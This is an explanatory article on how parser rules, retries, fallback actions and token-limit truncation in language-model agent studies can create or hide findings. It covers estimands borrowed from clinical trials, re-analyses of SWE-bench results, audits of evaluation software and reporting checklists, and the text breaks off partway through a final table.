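# How parser failures, retries and invalid actions can drive the results of language-model agent studies

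## What invalid outputs are and how they enter a result

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, connected to software that turns its text into actions. In an agent study, researchers have the agent make choices, often many in a row, in a setting such as a card game, a negotiation or a simulated market. They record the choices and use them to judge how capable the model is, or whether it tends to cooperate, bluff or take risks.

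A language model produces only text, so someone has to write a program that decides which action the text represents and what happens when it represents none. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) surveyed 28 simulations and found that published studies seldom describe this program fully. Yet its rules for handling unusable text can create, hide or reverse a finding.

### From the prompt to the score

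The harness is the software that prompts the model, reads its output, carries out the actions and records the results. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its harness step by step. The study had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em poker to measure their appetite for risk, and a single decision in the game shows each step from prompt to recorded result.

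When a player's turn comes, the harness sends the model a prompt that describes the state of the hand (the player's own cards, the pot, the other players' chips) and lists the legal actions. The reply should be in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data, and name one action (fold, call or raise), with an amount. The parser, the part of the harness that extracts an answer, first tries to read the whole reply as JSON. If that fails, it takes the first JSON object it can find. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once wrote out its reasoning before a fold in well-formed JSON, despite an instruction to add no commentary, and the parser recovered the fold.

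The harness then checks whether the reply is valid. If the reply is empty, lacks an action or uses an unknown label, the harness retries, meaning it calls the model again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro once wrote "raises" where the harness accepted only "raise", and got the word right on the second attempt. After 60 failed attempts, the program stops with an error. If the action is readable but the rules of poker forbid it at that moment, the harness substitutes a call, or a fold if calling is not legal, without asking for a new reply. This substitute is called a fallback action. The handling rule is the full set of instructions for whether to repair unusable text, retry, substitute something, exclude the case or score a failure.

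The simulator then applies the action, the other players see it, and the next prompts describe the changed table. The harness stores a record, and the researchers compute their scores from the accumulated records. Two of these scores are Participation, the share of hands in which a player voluntarily puts in chips before the first shared cards appear, and Proactiveness, the share in which the player raises at that stage. Under the handling rule just described, a forbidden raise becomes a call, so it counts toward Participation but not Proactiveness. In a less detailed log this call would look like any other, but Rong and colleagues log the requested action, the raw reply and every retry, so a reader can trace the conversion.

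Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. (A run is one complete episode, game or simulation.) Of the entries they scored, 31 dropped failures without showing a count, 11 included them in the score without saying so, and 9 logged them away from the result.

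### A defection that no model chose

An invented example based on the prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difficulty. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets none. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, but both players score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Over many rounds, the players can reward and punish each other, so the repeated game is a standard way to study cooperation.

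Suppose that two models, A and B, have cooperated in every round so far. The harness limits each reply to a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text, and requires some reasoning followed by a last line that names the move. In round six, A is still comparing the payoffs when it reaches the limit, so its reply ends mid-sentence, without the last line. The programmer has set the parser to count a missing move as "defect", so A receives 5 points and B receives none. The data file records that A defected in round six, although A never named a move.

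That row looks the same as one recording a defection that A actually named, so anyone who computes A's cooperation rate from the file will count it as a defection. B is also told in its next prompt that A defected. If B defects in return, B's move is legible, legal and its own choice, but it responds to a move that A never made.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found that their own harness had stored empty replies as defections in a game with these same payoffs.

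### Kinds of invalid output and their causes

An invalid output is any output that the harness cannot use as given. A parse failure occurs when the parser extracts no answer or action. An invalid action is one that the parser reads correctly but the rules or the environment do not allow. Studies use different terms for these. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which models play chess, uses "wrong actions" for text that its program cannot read and "wrong moves" for readable but illegal moves. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), a test of agents in interactive environments, uses "invalid action" for both kinds of failure, but only after all three permitted replies have failed.

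Token limits are a common cause of invalid outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training reasoning models, describes how this happens. These models write out long working before they answer. A researcher caps the length of the reply, often with a limit copied from a setup for models that answer at once. If the working reaches the cap, the reply is cut off before the answer and the attempt scores zero, even if the answer would have been correct.

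Token limits can leave many replies incomplete. In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how models assign credit to different nations, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23 percent of cases. The figure rose to about 95 percent when the researchers switched off the model's internal deliberation, which is good evidence that the deliberation had been using up the token limit. A high limit does not always prevent the problem. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study on legal documents, records replies that reached 32,768 tokens without a final answer.

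Truncation can leave a broken sentence, as with player A, or an empty reply. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) describes empty replies in a setup where the reasoning and the answer share one token limit, so a model that uses it up while reasoning returns nothing visible. This happened on 42 of 234 first attempts. The paper also reports that longer or noisier prompts lead to longer reasoning. In a study that compares prompts, two conditions (a condition is one of the models, prompts or settings under comparison) can therefore fail at different rates under the same token limit.

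A reply in the wrong format, by contrast, is complete and may well name a choice. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of coordination games with a message stage and an action stage, some models occasionally sent a correctly formed message when the harness required an action. DeepSeek's "raises" is another example of a wrong-format reply.

An illegal move occurs when a model follows the required format but requests an action the rules forbid. In one subset of 76 models in *LLM CHESS*, 54 had games that ended abnormally. The authors attribute most of these failures to models that could not call the right tools, and a smaller share to illegal moves.

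An invalid output can be a fluent refusal. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to judge people in short scenarios as "good" or "bad". A high share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were unparsable because it declined to pass judgment on so little information. A parser that searches for one of two words cannot distinguish such a refusal from garbled text, although a person reading the replies easily can.

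*V-ICAL Bench* also counts runs that reach the maximum number of steps and runs in which the agent dies in the environment. Losing in either way is not itself an invalid output, because an agent can reach either outcome with legible, legal actions, and the record then shows what it did.

### Failures that the model did not cause

Infrastructure failures are calls that fail because of the network, the provider or the environment, and not because of what the model wrote. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) set separate rules for these failures and for unusable replies. Their models had to estimate the probability of a hidden state from several reports. When a reply was unreadable, truncated, empty or a refusal, the harness did not retry. It recorded the prior probability stated in the prompt and flagged the entry. After a network error, a timeout or a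 server error, it could resend the same input once.

The reason for the split is probably that repeating a call after a refusal discards something the model wrote and samples again, perhaps until the model complies, while repeating a call after a network error discards no model output. One weakness of the scheme is that a repeated call that fails again counts as a model failure, though it gets its own flag. This seems to have had little effect, since GPT-6 Luna's eleven final failures were nine refusals and two truncations.

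The cause also matters when the failure is the model's own. Truncation depends partly on a limit the researcher chose. An illegal chess move may be direct evidence of the skill under study, while a refusal may be the model's considered response to the question. If a study handles all of these by one rule, its result combines different facts in a single number. Researchers need to tell the cases apart to choose a sensible rule for each.

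It is often impossible to determine afterwards what caused an invalid or missing output. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how models reason about opponents, warns that an incomplete reply does not prove that the token limit cut it off, because some of the study's older software never exported the reason generation stopped. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* reports a request to Gemini Pro that has no stored answer, and the error record is equally consistent with a failed transmission and a failure to decode the response.

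### Invalid-output dependence

Researchers have described the resulting problem as a truncation artifact, a parser default or a difference in reporting rules. All of these can be called invalid-output dependence. A conclusion such as "A cooperates less than B" has this dependence if it would no longer hold were the invalid outputs absent or handled by another defensible rule. A small shift in an average is not enough, because almost any change of rule will cause one.

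Truncated replies distorted a result in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which tested whether reasoning before the answer keeps a model from settling on a wrong one, such as walking to the car wash and leaving the car at home. Reasoning seemed to help when the limit was 1,024 tokens, with the model in thinking mode committing to the wrong answer in 45 to 95 percent of attempts, depending on the condition. But 35 replies contained no commitment, and 31 of those were cut off at the limit before reaching an answer, which lowered the error rate. When the researchers regenerated all 210 thinking-mode replies with a limit of 4,096 tokens, none was truncated, the range rose to 85 to 100 percent, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

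A high failure rate does not necessarily mean that failures drove the result. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), models repeatedly revised an estimate after seeing their neighbours' estimates, and when a model's calls kept failing, the harness reused its previous estimate. In one trial, 37.87 percent of the entries were reused in this way. The researchers left these entries out of their main summaries, and including them changed none of the main classifications in that task. As the researchers acknowledge, this comparison cannot show what would have happened if the calls had succeeded, because the neighbours had seen the reused estimates in either case.

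Even rare parse failures can change a result. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) excluded parse failures that made up less than 1 percent of trials for every model and game. In a plain average over separate trials, failures that rare can move a share by less than one percentage point, which is harmless if two models differ by twenty points but not if they differ by half a point. When each move depends on earlier ones, a single failure can change the rest of the run. If player B answers any defection by defecting for the rest of the game, the one defection that the harness entered in round six turns unbroken cooperation into lasting conflict. Rare failures do not always have this effect. When Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published simulation in which agents settle on a shared name, fewer than 1 percent of calls failed to parse,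 and a different fallback left the main result at 0.35, though with only 20 runs for each version.

Failures can affect a result in three ways. First, the harness can record a fallback action that the analysis then counts as the model's choice, as happened with A's defection. Second, a study can drop or redraw failed outputs, as *Byzantine Cheap Talk* does with any round that is still unreadable after one further prompt. The results then describe only the occasions when the models produced usable text. Third, the handling of a failure can change the model's later behaviour. In *GPTNT* (2026), a bomb-defusal game for pairs of models, an unreadable reply becomes "do nothing" and the next prompt includes a notice of the error.

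## Decide what a failed output should count as

How to count a failed output depends on what the study is meant to measure. Suppose a model returns an empty reply in 30 percent of the rounds of a cooperation game. A company that wants to deploy the model needs to count those failures, because its customers will run into them. A researcher who wants to know whether the model is cooperative has a different problem, because an empty reply is neither cooperation nor defection.

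In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. A study with invalid outputs has three main candidate estimands, and a rule for handling those outputs that suits one can badly distort estimates of another.

### Three estimands

The deployed-system estimand is the performance of the model and its harness together, under the conditions in which people will use them. Invalid outputs are therefore part of the result. The study should copy the product's token limit, number of retries and fallback action, then score whatever the system produces, counting an attempt as a failure if it yields nothing usable. The study should not add a fallback that the product lacks. For example, it should record an empty reply as "defect" only if the real system would also defect.

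The valid-output estimand is how the model behaves when it gives a valid output. The matching rule is to exclude invalid outputs and publish the failure rate for each condition beside the result, because readers can easily misread the result without that rate. Masters and colleagues give an example from simple-evals, a collection of evaluation scripts. Its score for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, divides correct answers by attempted ones, so a model that hedges whenever it is unsure can look almost arbitrarily accurate.

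The all-valid estimand is what the model would have chosen, on average, had every output been valid. Claims about a model's dispositions, such as "A cooperates less than B", are usually about this quantity. It is the hardest to estimate because it includes choices that nobody observed, and substituting a fallback action does not reveal them. Excluding failed outputs works only if the model would have chosen similarly in the failed cases and the others, which is doubtful when failures cluster in long or difficult cases. It is better to recover the choice where the text contains one, as with the poker player that wrote "raises", and otherwise to fix the cause of the failures and collect the data again.

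Some evaluations avoid the problem by never asking for free text. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a model built for European languages, does this for base models, which have had no training in following instructions. It adds each candidate answer to the question and computes the probability the model assigns to the resulting text. The most probable candidate counts as the model's answer, so every question yields a valid one. This is a serious limitation for an agent that reasons before it acts, because the model selects an answer without any written reasoning and might select a different one after working through the problem.

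The all-valid estimand doesn't suit refusals well, because it describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have answered if forced to call people good or bad, which is a different situation. A study of the model's judgement should probably report refusal as a separate outcome.

### The precedent in clinical trials

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty in drug trials. Some patients stop taking the drug, switch to another or die before the final measurement, and the result depends on how the analysts handle these cases. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, addressed this in its 2019 guideline ICH E9(R1). The guideline uses the term "intercurrent events" for events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Under the guideline, trial planners should define the estimand,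 the treatment effect they want to estimate, before they choose a method of analysis, and state how that definition accounts for each kind of event.

The guideline describes five strategies. Under a treatment-policy strategy, analysts use the patient's final measurement whether or not the event occurred. Under a composite strategy, they build the event into the outcome, for instance by counting patients who stopped the drug as non-responders. Both resemble the deployed-system estimand, where the study scores the end result after any retries and counts an unusable output as a failure. Under a hypothetical strategy, analysts estimate what would have happened without the event, as in the all-valid estimand. Under a while-on-treatment strategy, they use only measurements taken before the event. In a repeated game, that would mean analysing play up to the first failure, such as the five rounds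 of cooperation before player A ran out of tokens.

The fifth strategy, principal stratum, can restrict a comparison to patients who would have stayed on whichever drug they received. Analysts cannot simply compare the patients who did stay on each drug, because the two groups may differ. Comparing A's valid outputs with B's, as the valid-output estimand does, has the same problem if A fails on the hard cases and B does not.

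Agent researchers can give both models the same cases and keep those on which both produced a valid output. Clinical trials usually can't do this, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. The match is imperfect because a model that produces a valid output once may fail on the next attempt. Repeated sampling would show how often this happens.

ICH E9(R1) also separates intercurrent events from missing data, which are useful measurements that nobody collected. A blood sample lost in the post is missing data, and its loss has nothing to do with the drug. The nearest equivalent in an agent study is an infrastructure failure, which supports Shao and colleagues' decision to resend an input after a network error but not after a refusal. A parse failure differs from a patient abandoning a drug, though, because it depends partly on the researchers' own parser, so they can often prevent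 it.

### What a fallback action does to an average

Simple arithmetic shows how much a fallback action can matter. Suppose a harness records N outputs and a share f of them is invalid. The (1 − f)N valid outputs contribute (1 − f)N times their own mean. Each of the fN invalid outputs contributes the fallback value. Adding the two totals and dividing by N gives the mixture formula:

as-recorded mean = (1 − f) × valid-only mean + f × fallback value

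The as-recorded mean averages every action the harness stored, including fallback actions, while the valid-only mean averages only valid outputs. Suppose cooperation scores 1 and defection scores 0, and the model cooperates in 90 percent of its valid outputs in each of two conditions. In one condition 1 percent of outputs are invalid, and in the other 30 percent are.

| Handling rule | Cooperation, 1% invalid | Cooperation, 30% invalid | Apparent difference |
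|---|---|---|---|
| Enter "defect" | 89.1% | 63.0% | −26.1 points |
| Enter a random move | 89.6% | 78.0% | −11.6 points |
| Enter "cooperate" | 90.1% | 93.0% | +2.9 points |
| Exclude | 90.0% | 90.0% | none |

The valid behaviour is identical in both conditions, but a researcher whose harness records failed outputs as "defect" would report a large fall in cooperation, and one whose harness records them as "cooperate" would report a small rise. When the valid-only means are equal, the apparent difference is the difference in failure rates multiplied by the gap between the fallback value and the valid-only mean. With a "defect" fallback, that is 0.29 × (0 − 0.9), or −26.1 percentage points.

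A fallback value can distort results even when both conditions fail equally often. If each fails 30 percent of the time and the means of their valid outputs are 20 points apart, using the same fallback value for both shrinks the recorded gap to 14 points.

Excluding failed outputs in this example gives only the mean for valid outputs. Calculating the all-valid mean would require replacing the fallback value in the formula with the model's unobserved rate of cooperation in the failed cases. With 30 percent of outputs invalid, the all-valid mean could lie anywhere from 63 percent, if the model would have cooperated in none of those cases, to 93 percent, if it would have cooperated in all of them. The formula also treats the valid-only mean as fixed, so it suits separate trials better than repeated games, where a substituted move can change later valid moves.

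### Missing patches on SWE-bench Verified

Masters and colleagues measured this kind of effect in public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in a real software project by submitting a patch (a file of changes to the code). They compared SWE-agent and Agentless, two systems that had both submitted results using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent had no patch for 50 of the tasks, and Agentless had none for 4.

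Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points when the missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 points when they are excluded. These figures come from a re-analysis of old submissions, so they are evidence about handling rules, not about how well current agents repair software.

A missing patch earns zero, so the as-recorded score here is the valid-only score times (1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks with no patch. The two gaps together imply that SWE-agent solved roughly 23 percent of all 500 tasks and Agentless roughly 39 percent. Excluding tasks with missing patches raises SWE-agent's score to about 26 percent and barely changes Agentless's.

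Someone choosing between the two systems should use the 15.6-point gap, since a missing patch leaves the problem unfixed. Both systems run the same model, so the comparison is between the software around it, and delivering a patch is part of what that software is for. The 13.3-point gap covers only submitted patches, which come from different sets of tasks, 450 for one system and 496 for the other. It would be fairer to compare the systems only on the tasks where both submitted a patch, of which there must be at least 446. Agentless leads under either rule.

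### Whether format belongs in the score

Researchers disagree about whether a model should lose marks for an answer in the wrong format. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that formatting should be assessed in tests designed to measure it, such as IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions. In other tests, minor differences such as bold or italic type should not unduly affect the score.

The report supports this by comparing a pattern-matching parser with a human reader. On 100 grade-school maths problems, the human accepted 92 of Llama-3.3-70B's answers, while the parser accepted only 57. On another test, the parser changed which of two models scored higher. *EuroLLM-22B* therefore uses other language models to judge whether each answer matches the correct one. It also lets every model write up to its maximum length so that wordy models can finish their answers.

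The opposing position, that an unusable output is a real failure of the system, is most convincing where a program has to act on the output. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether models can issue correct commands to other software. Its code gives no credit for a call it cannot parse but still counts the case in the denominator. That seems right, because a malformed command does nothing, and a judge that gave credit for the intended command would overstate how well the system works. The prompt in the *EuroLLM-22B* comparison also asked models to answer with "the answer is X", so they did not have to guess the format.

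For the deployed-system estimand, *EuroLLM-22B* is right if a person reads the output, because bold type does no harm. But if a strict program reads it, the failures are real and the lenient score is too high.

Under the valid-output estimand, a format error should count toward the failure rate, not as a wrong answer, and a more lenient parser enlarges the set of valid outputs. Under the all-valid estimand, the case for lenient parsing is strong, but only for replies that contain an answer. For example, a judge can read a letter despite the asterisks around it, but cannot find a choice in an empty reply.

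Obeying a format and solving a problem also appear to be separate abilities. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports instruction following separately from accuracy for 53 models tested on elementary arithmetic. Phi-3-mini scored 96.6 percent on instruction following and 35.8 percent on accuracy, while Qwen3-4B scored 91.6 percent and 81.9 percent. A single score that penalised both kinds of error would hide this difference.

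Researchers can be lenient about format without being lenient about illegal moves. In a study of chess skill, for example, they can accept a move with a misplaced bracket and still count a legible but illegal move against the model.

### Rules in current use

A study can read replies leniently and still score failures strictly. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammatical judgement, asks models whether sentences in 30 languages contain an error and requires a one-word answer, yes or no. If a reply does not begin with either word, a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classifies it without seeing which model wrote it. This happens for fewer than 2 percent of replies, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked about 50 such cases per language. Fewer than 0.03 percent of replies remain unclassified. All of these are empty, and they count as wrong.

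Scoring an empty reply as wrong makes sense when a study is estimating how well a deployed system works, since an empty reply does not help the user. It is less suitable for claims about the model's behaviour, because an empty reply to a correct sentence then counts as a false alarm even though the model flagged no error. Burkert and colleagues also report that models tend to let errors pass, and it would be cleaner to exclude empty replies when measuring that tendency.

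There were so few failures that the choice can hardly matter overall, but they were unevenly spread across models. One model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 47 percent of the empty replies. If it was one of 82 equally sized configurations, its failure rate could be a little over 1 percent, nearly forty times the average.

Other software excludes failures. According to Masters and colleagues, AgentBench, a benchmark for agents, computes accuracy only over runs that ended without an error. This is a legitimate estimate of accuracy on valid outputs if the number of dropped runs is reported beside it.

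Reporting validity in its own column, as Srivastava and colleagues do with instruction following, keeps more information and lets readers with different questions use validity and accuracy separately. Researchers must still decide how an unreadable answer affects the accuracy column. The parser Srivastava and colleagues use tries the requested format first, then other methods, and finally rules of thumb for each task. It extracts an answer 98.7 percent of the time. The remaining 1.3 percent could matter in a close comparison if those replies came mostly from one model.

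Some harnesses mix rules in a way that fits none of the three estimands. Masters and colleagues found that SWE-bench's own grading code counts a task as a failure when the testing environment breaks down, but drops the task from the denominator when the agent's patch is empty. This penalises the agent for infrastructure failures but not for its own failure to produce a patch.

Different packages can also score the same event differently. If the testing environment times out once, SWE-bench's code records 0 successes out of N tasks, while SWE-agent's records 0 out of N − 1. A third package, verifiers, may retry and record 1 out of N.

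### Fix the rule before collecting data

Researchers should write down the estimand and the handling rule before they collect any data. Once they have the data, they can see which rule favours their hypothesis, and in the worked example the choice of rule alone can turn a 26-point fall into a 3-point rise. A short pilot usually shows which kinds of failure to plan for.

One study may need several rules. ICH E9(R1) allows different strategies for different events within a trial, and a chess study could likewise count illegal moves as losses, repair formatting mistakes and resend a prompt after a network error. The table below gives a starting point. Whichever rules it uses, the study should also report the failure rate for each condition.

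| Research question | Estimand | Handling rule |
|---|---|---|
| How often will this agent complete the task for its users? | Deployed-system | Copy the product's limits, retries and fallback action. Count anything still unusable as a failure. |
| Can the model produce output that a strict program can use? | Deployed-system, with validity as the outcome | Count every invalid output as a failure. Do not repair, and retry only if the product would. |
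| How does the model behave when it makes a usable choice? | Valid-output | Exclude invalid outputs. |
| Which of two models does better on cases that both can handle? | Valid-output, on shared cases | Give both models the same cases and keep those where both outputs are valid. |
| Is one model more cooperative, or more willing to take risks, than another? | All-valid | Recover any choice the text contains. Remove the cause of the other failures and rerun. Enter no fallback action as the model's choice. |
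| How skilled is the model at a game with strict rules? | All-valid for format errors and truncation; illegal moves count as part of the skill | Recover legible moves from badly formatted text and rerun truncated replies. Score illegal moves as the game's rules or the study plan specify. |
| Will the model make this judgement at all? | Deployed-system, with refusal as an outcome | Record refusals as a separate category. Do not retry until the model complies. |

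## Record every attempt, including the failed ones

After a study, researchers can try a different rule for handling failed outputs only if the harness saved those outputs. If it saved only the final action for each turn, any reply that led to a retry is lost. Saving every attempt takes a few extra fields in the log, but researchers can't fill them in after the runs end.

### The attempt record

Each call to the model should have its own record, whether or not it produced a usable answer. Suppose the harness in the prisoner's dilemma example allows player A one retry before it enters "defect". The records for round six might look like this:

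| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Run, condition, round, player | Run 112, long prompt, round 6, A | Run 112, long prompt, round 6, A |
| Attempt number | 1 | 2 |
| Change to the prompt | None | Added a reminder to name the move on the last line |
| Raw text (stored whole; only the end appears here) | "…and if B defects here, then my total" | "…so I will keep cooperating with B." |
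| Stop reason | Token limit reached | Model finished |
| Tokens used and limit | 1,024 of 1,024 | 655 of 1,024 |
| Parser version and verdict | 1.3, no move found | 1.3, no move found |
| Cause of failure | Truncation | Wrong format |
| Action requested | None | None that the parser could read |
| Action executed | None | Defect |
| Who chose the action | Nobody | Harness, as a fallback |

These records show that the harness supplied the defection, even though A had decided to cooperate in its second reply. They also show that A wrote that reply to a slightly different prompt from the one it received in other rounds.

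The provider returns a stop reason with each reply, which shows whether the model finished or ran into a limit. Some older records in *Beyond Successful Play* lack it. The token count is a useful cross-check, but it should include any hidden reasoning. Masters and colleagues found that harnesses read different token counts for OpenAI's reasoning models, and that some under-report usage as a result.

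Each record needs separate fields for the parser's verdict and the cause of failure. The verdict is what the program did, but the cause is often someone's interpretation, so its field must allow "unknown". The record should also include the parser's version, because researchers often repair a parser halfway through a study and end up with old and new verdicts in the same file.

Recording the requested action separately from the executed one matters most for illegal moves, such as the forbidden raises that became calls in the poker study.

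The harness should write the raw text to disk before the parser runs, so that a parser crash cannot lose the output. It should also never delete a record. SWE-agent removes a task from its file of submitted answers when the run exits early, for instance after exceeding its cost limit, so whoever grades the file sees fewer tasks and no sign of a failure. Missing attempts also distort reported costs. SWE-agent counts the tokens of every attempt at a call, while mini-swe-agent, a smaller related agent, counts only the last, so their figures for a task with retries can differ by 30 to 100 percent.

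Storage is rarely a good reason to record less. Masters and colleagues published records of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a user. These records take up about 91 kilobytes per run. The largest set they list, from a suite of multi-agent systems, takes up about 4 megabytes per run.

### What published simulations report

Downes and colleagues provide the evidence that published simulations seldom describe this part of the harness. They extended ODD, a standard template for describing simulations in which many individual agents follow rules. Their extension, ODD+LLM, adds items for each point where a simulation calls a language model. Five of these items concern "resolution", the step from the model's output to an action.

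The review scored each item in its 28 papers by whether someone with only the paper and its linked materials could rebuild that part of the simulation without guessing. An item scored 0 if the paper left it undetermined, 1 if the paper named it but left open something that could affect behaviour, and 2 if nothing had to be guessed.

| Resolution item | What the paper should state | Papers scoring 0 | Papers scoring 2 |
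|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The exact extraction procedure | 11 of 28 | 3 |
| Validity constraints | What makes a readable output invalid | 10 of 28 | 3 |
| Retry policy | Number of retries, any change to the prompt, the final fallback | 23 of 27 | 0 |
| Failure action and cascade | What the system does, and what other agents observe | 23 of 26 | 0 |
| Failure rate | How often it happened | 25 of 27 | 0 |

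Of the papers scored on each item, 85 percent left the retry policy undetermined and 93 percent did not report the failure rate. The number of papers scored differs between items because the review left out any item that did not apply to a paper or that the coder could not verify.

One person did all the scoring, and nobody checked whether a second coder would agree. Choosing between 0 and 1 takes judgement, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a second coder would have to disagree about many papers to overturn the finding that retries and failure rates mostly go unreported. Downes and colleagues also chose the papers to cover seven types of simulation, not at random, so the figures may not hold for the field beyond these 28 papers.

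Their own filled-in example, for the naming simulation they rebuilt, shows that the items need little space. It includes the parser's code and explains that, after a failure, the simulation retries up to three times with an identical prompt, then picks at random from the permitted names. The other agents see this pick as an ordinary name. The failure rate is 0.4 percent, or 127 of about 32,000 calls.

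That rate pools eight versions of the simulation, so it could hide a higher rate in one of them. If all 127 failures had occurred in one version, that version would have failed about 3 percent of the time. The rate also doesn't separate calls that succeeded on a retry from those that ended in a random choice. Anyone using ODD+LLM to compare conditions should report failures by version and by outcome, which is easy to do.

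### What evaluation software does with failures

Authors are unlikely to report a number that their software never shows them. In April 2026, Masters and colleagues copied 50 code repositories, each at a fixed version, and read the code to see how it handled events such as a failed generation, an unreadable verdict from a judge model or a broken environment. They considered only maintained repositories whose own code computes a number that a paper might cite. They chose the repositories by category, so the audit does not estimate how common each practice is across all agent software. Each label points to particular lines of code, so the audit is easier to check than the review of papers.

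They scored each repository from 0 to 3. No repository scored 0, which was reserved for software that shows its failures beside the results. Nine entries scored 1 for logging serious failures elsewhere, 31 scored 2 for dropping them uncounted, and 11 scored 3 for absorbing them into the results. The entries total 51, one more than the number of repositories, because simple-evals treats failures differently in different tests and appears twice.

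The description of the middle group is loose, because the group includes aider, a coding assistant whose benchmark code keeps crashed tasks in the denominator and gives them no credit rather than dropping them. Scoring a failure as zero can be the right rule, as it is for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which is also among the 11. The audit shows only that, for all 11, a reader cannot tell from the headline score how many failures occurred.

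For example, FastChat, the code behind the MT-Bench test and the Chatbot Arena rankings, leaves out judgments it can't read. In MT-Bench, a judge model grades each answer. If the judge's reply contains no score in the expected format, the code records −1 and later removes every −1 before taking the average. It handles pairwise comparisons in much the same way, recording an unreadable verdict as "error" and excluding it before ranking the models. If the judge's replies are unreadable more often for one model than for another, the two models' averages cover different sets of questions, and readers can't tell this from the published score.

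When an error occurs, WebArena, a test of agents on websites, logs it, moves on to the next task and averages the remaining scores. HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, also skips missing results, but it scored 1 because its full output file contains enough information to work out how many are missing.

Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has the safest default of the cases described here. According to AISI's *Handling Errors*, an evaluation fails by default as soon as any sample (one test case) has an error, but users can allow a set number or share of errors or switch the check off. According to AISI's command reference *inspect eval-retry*, the framework does not retry samples by default, and users can let the remaining samples finish before the evaluation fails.

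When the evaluation stops, nobody can overlook the failure. But users can turn the check off, and Masters and colleagues found that the software then gives no count of failures by category, which is why Inspect AI also scored 1. If users instead set a tolerance of 10 percent, one condition could lose a tenth of its samples while another loses none. The check also covers only errors that interrupt a sample. A complete reply with no readable answer may not raise such an error, so researchers still have to count parse failures themselves.

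### The drops manifest and the checklists

To make such omissions visible, Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each study. The card contains the full record of every run and the rules used to turn those records into scores. Each score comes with a "drops manifest", which lists the fields and rows used in the calculation, the filters and exclusions the researchers applied, and the kinds of information the score discards.

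For a cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma, the manifest might state that the calculation read each executed action but not its source, and excluded twelve runs after network errors. A reader would then know that the average could include fallback actions. The software that accompanies the proposal logs which fields and rows the scoring script reads, so researchers don't have to recall them. They do have to declare broader losses themselves, such as the loss of all timing information. If they cannot release some raw text for privacy or licensing reasons, the card states what is missing and why.

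The format is less specific about the attempts themselves. It stores each event's details in a free-form field and does not require the stop reason, the token limit or the requested action. A card could therefore follow the format and still lack what a reader needs to explain a failure. Masters and colleagues also acknowledge that cards do not prevent selective reporting.

Behavioural scientists have a shorter standard, GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. A panel of 80 experts chose its 14 items by vote. Researchers who follow it report the exact prompts, settings such as the token limit and the number of runs, and the code behind the model calls. They also describe any post-processing, such as filtering after format mismatches. The checklist has no item on retries, fallback actions or failure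 rates.

Conversation transcripts, the item closest to an attempt record, are now optional in the checklist because they fell one vote short. They received 66.2 percent of the votes from 80 voters, and inclusion required more than two-thirds. Feuerriegel and colleagues report that several experts voted against items they considered valuable because they wanted a minimum list that would suit almost any study. That is reasonable for a checklist that also covers researchers who use a model to label survey answers, but transcripts should be compulsory for agent studies.

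| | ODD+LLM | Rollout cards | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Exact procedure | Code or version of the scoring rule, where available | Description of post-processing; shared code |
| Retry policy | Required | No separate item | No item |
| Fallback action | The rule, and what other agents see | No separate item | No item |
| Failure rate | Required, but not by condition | Not required; readers can count logged failures | No item |
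| Raw outputs | Not required | Required, unless the card declares an omission | Optional |
| Exclusions from the score | No separate item | Required, in the drops manifest | Description of any filtering |

An agent study should publish both the ODD+LLM items and a rollout card, and add the fields from the attempt record that neither requires. The ODD+LLM items give the handling rule, which a reader might otherwise have to work out from the code. The card provides the data needed to try a different rule.

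None of the three asks for a breakdown of failures by cause. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) does include this in its scoring scheme. It gives full credit only for counts in named categories, tied to tasks or types of task, and not for a paragraph about typical mistakes. It credits the AgentBench paper for a table of error categories with counts. But the AgentBench code that Masters and colleagues audited leaves runs with errors out of its accuracy figure, so a benchmark can report failures in detail and still exclude them from its score.

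### The table to publish

Most readers will never open the raw records, so the paper should include a short table of counts for each condition. Clinical trial reports do something similar for patients, following a guideline called CONSORT. The numbers below are invented, and they count each decision by the model once, however many attempts it took.

| Decisions | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
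| Planned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
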